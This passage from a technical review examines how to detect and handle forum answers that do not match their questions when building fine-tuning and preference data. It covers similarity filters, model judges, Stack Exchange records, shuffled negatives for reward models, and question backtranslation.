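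In the rank test, hardly any of a million random passages will mention rusty pans, so the steel wool answer can easily rank first. The same happens in the Noisy Pair Corrector. If a proper answer scores 8 points above each of 255 random ones and the steel wool answer scores 7 points above them, their losses are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively, and both would fall well inside the low curve in the example above.

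The IFD score has the same weakness because both answers use words such as "rust", "pan" and "iron", which the question makes more likely. Suppose each answer has 100 tokens and a loss of 2.6 per token without the question. The question's subject might lower the total loss by 35 for both answers, and its specific request might lower it by another 5 for the proper one. The proper answer would then score 0.85 and the mismatched one 0.87, so no sensible threshold would separate them.

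Training on the faulty data makes tangential pairs harder to filter by loss. Shuffled pairs have no pattern, so a model can fit them only by memorising each one, which takes time. In tangential pairs, the question and answer share a subject, as they do in sound pairs, and a model that has learned only this pattern will already give them a low loss. Filters that rely on networks learning clean examples first are therefore much less useful for tangential pairs.

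The closest evidence on which mismatched pairs get past these filters comes from programming data. In *CoRNStack*, Suresh, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2024) paired functions from public code with their short descriptions. They kept a pair only if the code ranked in the top two for its description and the cosine similarity between them was above 0.7. A language model then judged random samples of 10,000 pairs and found that the code fully answered the description in 52.9% of the original pairs and 77.1% of the filtered ones, so nearly a quarter of the pairs that passed both filters still fell short. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, will have made mistakes, and its standard also excludes code that does most of what a description promises. But the code in the remaining failures must at least resemble its description, because those pairs passed both filters.

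Zhang and colleagues tried comparing the stored answer with answers to similar questions instead of random ones. Including these hard negatives in the detection step lowered the top-1 score on Natural Questions from 50.1% to 42.8%. The model couldn't reliably distinguish right answers from deliberately similar wrong ones, so its loss was high on sound pairs too and no longer separated them from mismatched pairs.

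Some recent pipelines include a mild version of this comparison. For their fine-tuning data, Sourty and colleagues collect the 2,048 passages closest to each question and drop the pair as probably weak if fewer than ten of them score clearly below the stored answer. A tangential answer will usually pass this test. A stricter rule would remove more tangential answers, but it would also remove good ones, since an answer to a related question may work just as well, as human judgements collected by Rosset and colleagues suggest.

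## Model judges, forum records and the cost of wrong removals

Filters based on similarity, ranking or likelihood let most tangential answers through. A language model used as a judge can compare what the asker wanted with what the reply offers, but it takes more compute per pair and also makes mistakes. Filtering by the forum's own records takes almost no compute, but it mostly catches replies that are obviously not answers. All of these methods also remove some good pairs.

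### Grading an answer against a written standard

The simplest judge is a language model prompted with the question, the answer and a description of each grade. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) used a five-point scale for answers to questions from the Reddit community AskReddit. An off-topic answer gets 1, a tangentially related one 2, and one that directly and completely addresses the question 5. On this scale, if the question is how to prevent rust, advice to scrub it off with steel wool should get a 2. A developer could filter out such mismatches by dropping every answer graded below 3.

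Some standards distinguish between kinds of failure. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) describes a competition entry whose judge gives 0 to a response such as "I don't know" and −1 to one that doesn't answer the question at all. This distinction also makes sense for training data, because an admission of ignorance doesn't mislead anyone.

Krishnappa and colleagues tested three judge models with 14 to 34 billion parameters on answers that five smaller models had written to 1,000 questions. The judges graded each answer with its own question and again with a random one. Average grades were 4.1 to 4.6 with the right question and 1.2 with the wrong one. But random mismatches are easy to detect, and embedding similarity also separated the two groups well. The researchers didn't compare the grades with human ratings, so the test can't show how the judges would handle a tangential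 answer.

### Working back from the answer to a question

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a less direct method. A language model receives only the answer and writes several questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then compares each of these with the original question *q*:

relevance = average of cos(*q*, generated question)

If three generated questions have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the original, the answer scores 0.8.

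To test the method, the researchers took 50 questions about Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one to each. The method's choice matched that of human annotators 78% of the time. ChatGPT agreed with the annotators 52% of the time when it graded each answer from 0 to 10, and 40% when it chose between the two directly. The judge was GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. The test also did not cover mismatches, because an incomplete answer still addresses its question.

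Later results are mixed. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024), the scores conflicted with those of subject experts. *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of the method for the programming language R, reports average relevance scores of 0.88 to 0.95, close to two annotators' averages of 0.96 to 1. But the annotators found nearly every answer relevant, so the test included hardly any mismatches.

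The last step, comparing the questions by cosine similarity, is a weak point for forum data. From the steel wool answer, a model would probably generate "How do I remove rust from a cast-iron pan?" An embedding model may place that question very close to "How do I stop my cast-iron pan from rusting?" Asking a language model whether the two questions ask for the same thing would probably work better.

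### How well judges agree with people

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic relevance labels with those of human assessors on a five-level scale. The track is part of the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups compare search systems on shared data. The best judge, a version of GPT-OSS 120B, gave the same label as the assessors 34% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.21. Another system matched 32% of the labels with a kappa of 0, so a judge can come close to the best raw agreement while doing no better than chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each matched 29%.

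These labels depended on how many parts of a long request a passage covered, which is harder to judge than whether a reply answers one question. Ranking search systems by the automatic labels also gave much the same order as ranking them by the human labels. But errors on single passages can average out in a ranking but not in a filter, which acts on each pair separately.

Model judges are more reliable when they give yes-or-no answers than when they choose among four grades. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages retrieved for short web searches. Agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.16 to 0.42 with two labels and 0.09 to 0.24 with four. With two labels, the judges called a passage relevant when people hadn't in 19% to 45% of all cases, and the reverse happened in only 2% to 11%. A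 filter built on such a judge would therefore tend to keep mismatched pairs rather than discard good ones. The judges' confidence was about as high when they were wrong as when they were right, so it didn't help identify the errors.

Forum questions may be harder to judge than these searches. *Still Fresh?* (2026) notes that short queries make a judge's task easier. For long Stack Overflow questions, it instead checks whether a document supports specific facts from a known answer. A developer cleaning forum data usually has no known answer to use.

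*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) reports the closest test on forum replies. Three experts from each community compared a model's reply with a real one, considering both relevance and whether each reply sounded like the community. In two of the communities, the combined verdict of several language models matched the expert majority in 78% and 75% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The test didn't measure relevance separately from community style, and the experts themselves agreed only moderately.

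Disagreement among people can make a model judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that model judges often appear to equal or surpass people when compared with a pooled human label. With a fairer human baseline, people did better overall than the judges on all three benchmarks.

Using several model judges doesn't necessarily help either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive a legal analysis was (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the humans). Yet each judge's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. These correlations must be low partly because the humans agreed so little that their average can't be very stable. But three models can also share a mistake,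 and a majority vote won't remove it.

### Short answers and repeated words

Yu and colleagues also rewrote passages without changing their meaning. Summaries got lower relevance labels than the originals, and longer versions of barely relevant passages got higher ones. In the AskReddit test, one of the three judges gave slightly higher grades to longer answers.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues added a sentence to irrelevant passages. For the search "do goldfish grow", one version answered the question without using its words, by saying that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger. Most judges gave that passage a middling label. When the researchers added only the words of the search, with no answer, judges often gave the top label, though two of the four mostly did not.

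Both biases would count against the reply "pectinex weak soln few hrs keep checkin" to the question about taking raspberries apart, because it is short and repeats none of the question's words. They would favour a reply that quotes the question and then goes off topic. Polished answers can also mislead model judges, as Zeng and colleagues found with ChatGPT. Stronger models have been released since, but nobody seems to have measured how well they recognise tangential forum answers.

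### What flags and deletions can catch

Stack Exchange's "not an answer" flag is for replies that make no attempt to answer. According to Meta Stack Exchange, partial answers, wrong answers and subtle cases don't qualify. Moderators handling the flag see the question only if they click through to it, so they can easily recognise a thank-you note but not an answer to a slightly different question.

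In *Why was my custom flag declined for an answer*, the programmer gunr2171 gives a clear example of a tangential answer that the site's rules protected. Someone had asked how to turn off a feature in Visual Studio Code, and one reply explained how to do it in Visual Studio, a different program with a similar name. gunr2171 flagged the reply with a note explaining the mix-up, but a moderator declined the flag because flags aren't for technical inaccuracies or wrong answers.

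The public dump covers posts, votes, comments and edits, but not these flags. A developer can see only that some answers are missing or have moved as a result. According to guidance for Server Fault on Stack Exchange, moderators can turn an answer into a comment if it comments on the question, or into an edit if it adds information to the question. Comparing two dumps shows which answers disappeared in between, but not why.

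### Acceptance, edits and reply structure

Acceptance is better evidence of a match than votes are, even with a high vote threshold, because the asker knows what the problem was. *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) quotes the site's explanation that an accepted answer "worked for him or her personally". According to the same text, many askers never come back to accept an answer, so a missing acceptance mark is weak evidence of a mismatch. Keeping only accepted answers would also leave at most one answer per question, which can work for supervised fine-tuning but leaves no preference pairs.

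*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared the community's choice of best answer with that of human evaluators, who saw only the text. The community and the evaluators agreed on 66% of 184 questions. The other 34% don't count as mismatches, because the evaluators often disagreed among themselves (alpha was 0.30) and an answer can be second best and still fit its question.

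Edit history is more useful, because it can repair a pair instead of removing it. A parser for the Stack Overflow dump on GitHub shows that the table of past versions records the post, the type of change and the date. A developer could use it as follows:

1. Find questions that someone edited after an answer appeared.
2. Ignore edits that changed only spelling, formatting or tags.
3. Pair the answer with the version of the question that was current when the answerer wrote it.
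4. If the answerer also revised the answer later, use the version of the question from that date, or send the pair to a judge.

In the example about sorting Hungarian names, this would restore the simple question that `sort()` answered. It would not help with a reply that didn't answer any version of its question.

When a forum records which post each reply answers, a script can use that structure to find remarks addressed to other users. Krishnappa and colleagues kept only direct replies to each AskReddit post, which excludes most of the conversation underneath. The replies they kept were still a mixture of jokes, anecdotes, brief opinions and longer arguments. A flat forum like Qatar Living doesn't record which post a reply answers, so a script has to look for clues such as "dear richard" at the start of a reply.

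### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Suppose 10% of 100,000 pairs are mismatched, and a filter catches 80% of the mismatched pairs but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Good | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |
| All pairs | 12,500 | 87,500 | 100,000 |

The filter's *recall*, the share of mismatched pairs it catches, is 80%. Its *precision*, the share of removed pairs that are mismatched, is only 64%, because it also removes 5% of the good pairs, which are nine times as numerous as the mismatched ones. The mismatch rate falls from 10% to 2.3%.

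The same filter would be less precise on cleaner data. If only 2% of the pairs were mismatched, it would remove 1,600 mismatched pairs and 4,900 good ones, a precision of about 25%.

A developer could have a language model recheck only the 12,500 flagged pairs, which costs an eighth as much as judging everything. Suppose the model restores 80% of the good pairs and 10% of the mismatched ones. The developer then removes 8,100 pairs, 89% of them mismatched, and 3.0% of the remaining data is mismatched. If the model instead restores half of the mismatched pairs, the mismatched share of the remaining data rises to 6.3%.

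Losing 4,500 good pairs at random would do little harm to a large fine-tuning set, as the LIMA results suggest, but filters don't make mistakes at random. They are especially likely to remove correct short replies, and most of the 2,000 mismatched pairs they miss will have tangential answers.

In preference data, it is better to delete a pair only when the chosen answer doesn't match the question, because pairs in which the mismatched answer was rejected help to teach relevance.

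### Answers that reject the question's premise

In the ELI5 validity study, 10% of the answers rejected an assumption in the question. Xu and colleagues classed those pairs as invalid, but they were selecting answers whose structure they could study, not choosing training data. In one such pair, someone asks why people can handle spicier food as they get older. The person answering doubts that they can, and points out that children happily eat spicy food where it is common. If that is right, the asker needed to know that the assumption was wrong.

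The main reason to keep these answers is that a model trained without them would see fewer examples of people questioning a false assumption, and might learn to explain things that aren't true. Other sources may not provide enough of these examples. In the same study, the annotators found that none of the 100 WebGPT answers rejected a premise without answering the question. The WebGPT writers may have corrected false assumptions and then answered anyway, which counts as valid under the study's rules.

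There are also good reasons to remove replies that reject a question's premise. The objection may be wrong, or the answerer may be brushing off a question they find silly. A model that learns from such replies could start arguing with people whose assumptions are sound. These replies are also hard to identify. Even after extra judgements on disputed pairs, annotators' agreement on which answers rejected a premise had a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.60 for answers that were simply not valid. For example, when asked why we can't tickle ourselves, someone jokes that they can and wonders whether they are a mutant. The reply rejects the premise, but the guidelines list it as no answer at all.

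It seems best to keep a premise-rejecting answer if it states its objection and gives a reason that applies to the question as stored, and to drop bare dismissals. A dataset with a narrow purpose, such as matching tasks to code, can leave out both kinds. In either case, the judge's instructions should give premise-rejecting answers their own label. The AskReddit scale has no such label, so a judge could reasonably give the reply about spicy food anything from 1 to 5.

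Without a separate label, the losses could be large and hard to notice. Suppose 10,000 of the 90,000 good pairs in the example contain premise-rejecting answers, and the filter flags 30% of those pairs. They would make up 3,000 of the 4,500 wrong removals. The filter would flag under 2% of the other good pairs, and its overall error rate would still be 5%.

### Checking a filter by hand

A filter's error rates on one forum may not hold on another, so a developer should measure them again on each new one. With the assumed numbers above, annotators might read 400 removed pairs and 1,000 kept pairs. They need both samples because the removed pairs alone can't show how many mismatches the filter missed. They would find about 256 mismatches among the removed pairs, for a precision of 64%, give or take 5 percentage points. Among the kept pairs they would find about 23, or 2.3%, give or take 1 point.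 Scaling both up to the full groups gives about 8,000 mismatched pairs removed and 2,000 kept, for a recall of 80%, with a likely range of 73% to 87%.

The annotators need the question's full text and pictures as the answerer saw them. They shouldn't see the votes, the acceptance mark, the author's name or the filter's decision, and the two groups should be mixed. The labelling procedure Nakov and colleagues used for the 2015 SemEval data is a good model, except that it dropped ties. Disputed pairs are probably also the ones a filter is most likely to get wrong, so leaving them out would make it look more accurate than it is. The labels should include "can't tell" as well as "answers the question", "rejects the premise with a reason", "tangential" and "unrelated".

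Shuffled pairs cannot replace this work. In the Arabic part of the same competition, which used questions about Islam, Nakov and colleagues first took wrong answers at random from other questions and found that this made the task too easy. They then built a harder test of 30 questions by searching for wrong answers that shared many words with each question.

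## Training against mismatched answers and rewriting questions

Developers can stop a mismatched answer from doing harm without deleting it. They can mark it as the rejected answer in a preference pair, which can teach a reward model to recognize mismatches. They can also have a language model write a new question that the answer fits. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly on data other than forum threads.

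### Shuffled answers as rejected examples

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, a Google DeepMind project, describe preference labels with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects:

- The question and the two answers determine *S*, how much better one answer serves the question than the other.
- The two answers alone determine *A*, the difference in features such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase.
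- *S* determines the label. There may or may not be another arrow from *A* to the label.

A good reward model would use only *S*, but ordinary preference data can't always show whether the arrow from *A* exists. The researchers prove this with the extreme case where *S* and *A* are perfectly correlated. For example, if *A* always equals 2*S*, then σ(4*S*) and σ(2*A*) give the same probability for every pair, although only the first uses the question.

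Answers to other questions break the correlation. The method shuffles the dataset twice, which gives each question its own two answers and four from elsewhere. These six answers form 15 pairs, with labels that follow three rules:

1. If both answers belong to the question (1 pair), keep the original label.
2. If only one belongs (8 pairs), that one wins.
3. If neither belongs (6 pairs), they tie.

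The oil and steel wool answers to the rusting pan question would each rank above a long, polished reply about mortgages, which would tie with a one-line reply about passports. Length therefore predicts the label less well than before.

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on these pairs removes the arrow from *A*, but that conclusion seems too strong. A reward model could get every shuffled pair right by checking the subject first, and still prefer the longer of two on-topic answers, where a length bias matters most.

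### What shuffling improved

The researchers started with about 700,000 preference pairs, 93,301 of them from the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes. Their reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B, reads a question with both answers and picks one. Many shuffled pairs are too easy for it to learn anything from, so the researchers ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only the pairs where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the originals.

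So about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million shuffled pairs they checked must have met that standard. Ties make up 2.1 million of the 4.9 million, so the ordinary model may have failed mainly by picking a winner where there was none. The totals don't show how often it preferred an answer written for a different question.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on the harder chat comparisons but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect that length and formatting matter less in mathematics and code.

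They then used each reward model to choose training pairs for a chat model, which they trained with direct preference optimisation:

| Reward model | MT-Bench score, out of 10 | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, which corrects only for length | 8.39 | 48.29% | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49% | 1,723 |
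| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73% | 1,722 |

ODIN uses no mismatched answers, yet it achieved over three-quarters of RRM's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly more than RRM's gain on MT-Bench. So these results are better evidence that shuffling reduces length bias than that it makes answers more relevant. The ties made little difference, which is convenient for developers who use the Bradley-Terry loss, because that loss has no natural way to record a tie.

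### Why forum answers break the second rule

The second rule assumes that every answer addresses the question it came with. Liu and colleagues argue that even the rejected answers should be acceptable, because a language model usually wrote them for that question. But their training data includes Reddit comments written by people, and some of those comments presumably don't address the question.

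Suppose someone posted instructions for resetting a router under the question about raspberries. The second rule creates four pairs that rank these instructions above answers that are just as irrelevant. If 10% of a forum's answers are mismatched, 10% of the higher-ranked answers in these new pairs will be mismatched too.

When the original answer is tangential, the new labels are defensible, since advice about steel wool does fit a question about rust better than advice about mortgages does. But training on them only helps the model recognise the subject. Only the original pair compares steel wool with oil, and its label still comes from votes. Rosset and colleagues used popular answers to similar questions, which suit this problem better than random answers.

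Shuffling still seems to help overall when the training pairs come from forum votes. In tests by Mao and colleagues, it raised the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on the Stanford pairs by three to four points. A developer could improve the second rule by having a model judge check each answer before it is used as a winner. That would take fewer judgements than checking every shuffled pair, because each answer appears in several pairs.

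### Learning from continuations of web pages

A developer can also train against mismatched text without any votes. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, did this with web pages about mathematics. Their method, reward-based scaling, works as follows:

1. Join the pages into one long text and cut it into pieces of 1,536 tokens.
2. Treat the first 512 tokens of each piece as the question and the other 1,024 as its answer.
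3. Within each batch, mark the true continuation as chosen and the continuations of the other pieces as rejected, and train with the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Add a small penalty on the squares of the scores to keep them close to zero.

A batch of 32 pieces gives 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons. The whole run used only 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 pieces.

With Llama 3.2 3B, this method raised the score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, and by up to 16.1 on its mathematics questions. Fan and colleagues measured these gains against a reward model with an untrained scoring layer, which typically scores about 26%. The trained model reached 36.2%, far below the 74.7% of a Skywork reward model of the same size. The method improves a reward model with data that is very easy to obtain, but it doesn't replace preference labels.

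Training on the web text may work better as a first stage. When the researchers then trained the model on a mixture of ordinary preference data, including the Stanford pairs, it gained 10.4 points, compared with 6.5 for a model trained on the mixture alone. Starting from a version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions gave a larger gain, 13.1 points.

The choice of wrong continuations had a large effect. The gain was 7.7 points when cuts could fall in the middle of a sentence, but only 0.8 when they had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues explain that the first version often put neighbouring parts of a page in the same batch, so the wrong continuations were on the same topic as the right one. The second version discarded many pieces, and those left in a batch had less in common.

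They didn't measure difficulty directly, and cutting text mid-sentence also lets the model use grammar to find the right continuation. Still, the result agrees with what Rosset and colleagues found with hard negatives. Larger batches, which supply more wrong continuations, also increased the gain, from 1.0 point with batches of 8 to 6.7 with batches of 16.

Better scores from a reward model don't always lead to much better answers. In one experiment, reinforcement learning with the best of these reward models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, raised a small Llama model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 26.8% to 42.0%. The same Qwen model with an untrained scoring layer raised it to 39.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the web text.

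A true continuation also isn't necessarily an answer. One page in the training data contains a problem about the height of a room and its result, followed by a request to report mistakes and a list of similar problems. Another is a physics forum thread that includes users' comments to each other. A reward model trained on continuations like these learns which texts belong together, so it could come to accept a reply to another commenter as readily as an answer.

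### Recovering the question from the answer

If an answer addresses a question, a reader can often guess the question from the answer. Lu and colleagues turned this idea into a training signal for reward models. Their method, CARP, first trains a separate model to make the guess:

1. Collect 20,000 questions with four answers each, one from an existing dataset and three from different language models.
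2. Convert every answer into a list of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at a time.
3. Train a decoder to predict the question's embedding from those features.
4. For each answer in the preference data, record the decoder's squared error, *s*. A low error means that the question was easy to recover.

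The four answers share a question but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common. In a test with 300 answers, each paired with a longer or more flattering rewrite, the original had the lower error 87.7% of the time.

The reward model then trains with an altered Bradley-Terry loss, in which *k* sets the strength of the new signal:

loss = −log σ((r_chosen − r_rejected) + k × (s_chosen − s_rejected))

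Suppose the chosen answer already scores 2 points higher. In ordinary training, the slope of the loss is about 0.12. If the chosen answer makes the question easier to recover and the new term is −1, the slope rises to 0.27, so the pair has more than twice the weight in training. If the chosen answer seems to miss the question and the new term is +1, the slope falls to 0.05. Votes for off-topic answers in forum data would therefore count for less.

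However, the method would undo this in the worst cases, because it switches off the new term and counts the vote in full when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a threshold. Lu and colleagues added the threshold because a refusal to help with a harmful request looks off-topic even when it is the right response. About 7% of their training pairs exceeded it. In a forum dataset, the pairs above the threshold would include those where voters chose the most obviously irrelevant answers. A developer would do better to apply the threshold only to harmful requests.

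With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, CARP raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%. RRM reached 85.93% on the same data, though the researchers had to adapt it to a loss without ties. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RRM did slightly better than CARP, at 75.51% against 74.54%.

Lu and colleagues also tested relevance by comparing a lengthened answer with a lengthened version that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and CARP did so 64.2% of the time. This test is close to the problem of tangential answers, and CARP still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can favour an answer that is on topic but incorrect. The steel wool answer mentions both rust and cast iron, so a decoder could probably use it to recover most of the question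 about preventing rust.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) has a similar aim but needs no decoder for the question. It divides a reward model's internal features into two groups and lets only one affect the score.

### Writing a question for the answer

The other alternative to deletion is to keep the answer and replace the question with one that the answer fits. The comment about raspberry stains, for example, would be a reasonable answer to "Will raspberry juice ruin my dress?"

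The best-known method for writing such questions is *instruction backtranslation*. Its name comes from machine translation, where researchers create training pairs by having a model translate text back into the source language. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, applied it to web pages:

1. **Seed pairs.** Take 3,200 good question-answer pairs written by people.
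2. **Backward model.** Fine-tune a language model on these pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the question from the answer. The loss is −log p(question | answer).
3. **New questions.** Cut web pages into self-contained passages, and have the backward model write a question for each of 502,133 passages.
4. **Selection.** Fine-tune another copy of the language model on the seed pairs in the normal direction, then ask it to rate every new pair from 1 to 5. Keep only the best.
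5. **Second round.** Train an improved model on the seed pairs and the selected pairs, use it to rate all the new pairs again, and train the final model on the new selection.

The strictest selection kept 41,821 pairs, about 8%. The model's answers kept improving as the researchers added selected pairs, but adding more data without selection didn't improve them. Training on the rating model's choices helped even though the rating model wasn't very precise.

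The final 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat an older OpenAI model in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. LIMA, a model of the same size trained on 1,000 examples drawn partly from forums, won 62.7%. Humpback had about 45 times as many examples, and they came from different sources, so these results don't show that model-written questions are better than real ones.

Nobody appears to have used the method to repair mismatched forum pairs. A developer who tried it would probably want to keep the original question wherever it fits and write a new one only for answers that a filter flags. Some replies, such as "thanks everyone", would still have to be removed because they don't answer any sensible question.

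### Newer versions and their checks

A written question can also fail to match its answer. *HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks for this when making training data for the humanities and social sciences. A language model answers the written question without seeing the source document, and the pipeline keeps the pair only if the model's answer and the document agree on the main points.

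This check raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model across eight groups of tests from 51.26 to 55.22. About 60% of the gain came from the group of tests with long texts, so the check may matter less for short forum answers. The average rose to 57.84 when a language model was given the document and wrote new answers, but the training data then no longer consisted of human answers.

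The same check could help find mismatched pairs in the first place. A model asked how to stop a pan from rusting would probably recommend drying and oiling it, which doesn't agree with an answer about steel wool. But the check would also reject good answers that the model didn't produce, such as using Pectinex on raspberries.

Other recent methods change how the questions are made. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) doesn't use the seed pairs, and *AIR* (2025) uses backtranslation to produce more complex instructions. *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the existing question and adds requirements that the answer already meets. That would be a poor way to fix a mismatched pair, because the question would still include the part that the answer misses.

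Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, start from questions that people really asked. They turned queries from search engines, chatbots and forums, including Reddit and Stack Exchange, into about 18 million templates with gaps for the specific details. One template asks for free apps that convert a file from one format to another. The pipeline then

- finds templates that suit a document;
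- fills the gaps with details from the document;
- builds an answer in which at least 80% of the text is copied from the document;
- has a judge model rate the pair from 1 (off-topic) to 5, and keeps it if it scores 4 or more.

The researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens. The model trained on these pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a collection of mostly factual questions. A model trained on the original documents scored 24.0%, and one trained on another set of machine-written questions scored 27.1%. Removing the judge generally made the results worse. The experiment tested a model's main training rather than fine-tuning, but it suggests that borrowing the form of real questions is worthwhile.

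### Losing the asker's words and the voters' judgement

People often ask vague questions, leave out important details or use the wrong name for something. A question written from the answer usually lacks these faults, because its author already knows what the answer covers. Peng and colleagues even require each instruction to summarise the document's key points and describe its structure. A model trained only on such questions would get little training in working out what someone means. Patel and colleagues' templates preserve some of the asker's phrasing, but not their situation.

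Rewriting a question is especially likely to remove a false assumption. Suppose a filter wrongly flags the reply questioning whether people can handle spicier food as they get older. A language model might then write the question "Do people tolerate spicier food as they age?" to fit the reply. The new pair matches, but it no longer shows how to respond to someone who takes the claim for granted.

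Votes are harder to carry over to a rewritten question. Readers voted on the answer after seeing it under the original question, next to other answers. After the rewrite, there are no other answers to compare it with, and its 40 upvotes don't show how well it answers the new question. They might be a better guide than before if most of the voters had come with the problem the new question describes, but the public data doesn't record why anyone voted. Rewriting is therefore easier to justify for supervised fine-tuning, which needs no votes, than for preference data.

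A developer could still build new preference pairs from both questions, with the oil answer preferred for the question about preventing rust and the steel wool answer preferred for the question about removing it. A reward model that scores answers without using the question can't rank both pairs correctly.

*Suri* (2024) describes a related technique for training models to write long texts. It pairs one text with two instructions, one that fits and one that has been corrupted, and trains the model to prefer the one that fits. A reward model trained this way might learn only to spot corrupted instructions. Using two sensible questions with the same two answers avoids that shortcut, but a language model would have to write the second question, and someone would need to check that the original answer fits the new question less well than the other answer does.
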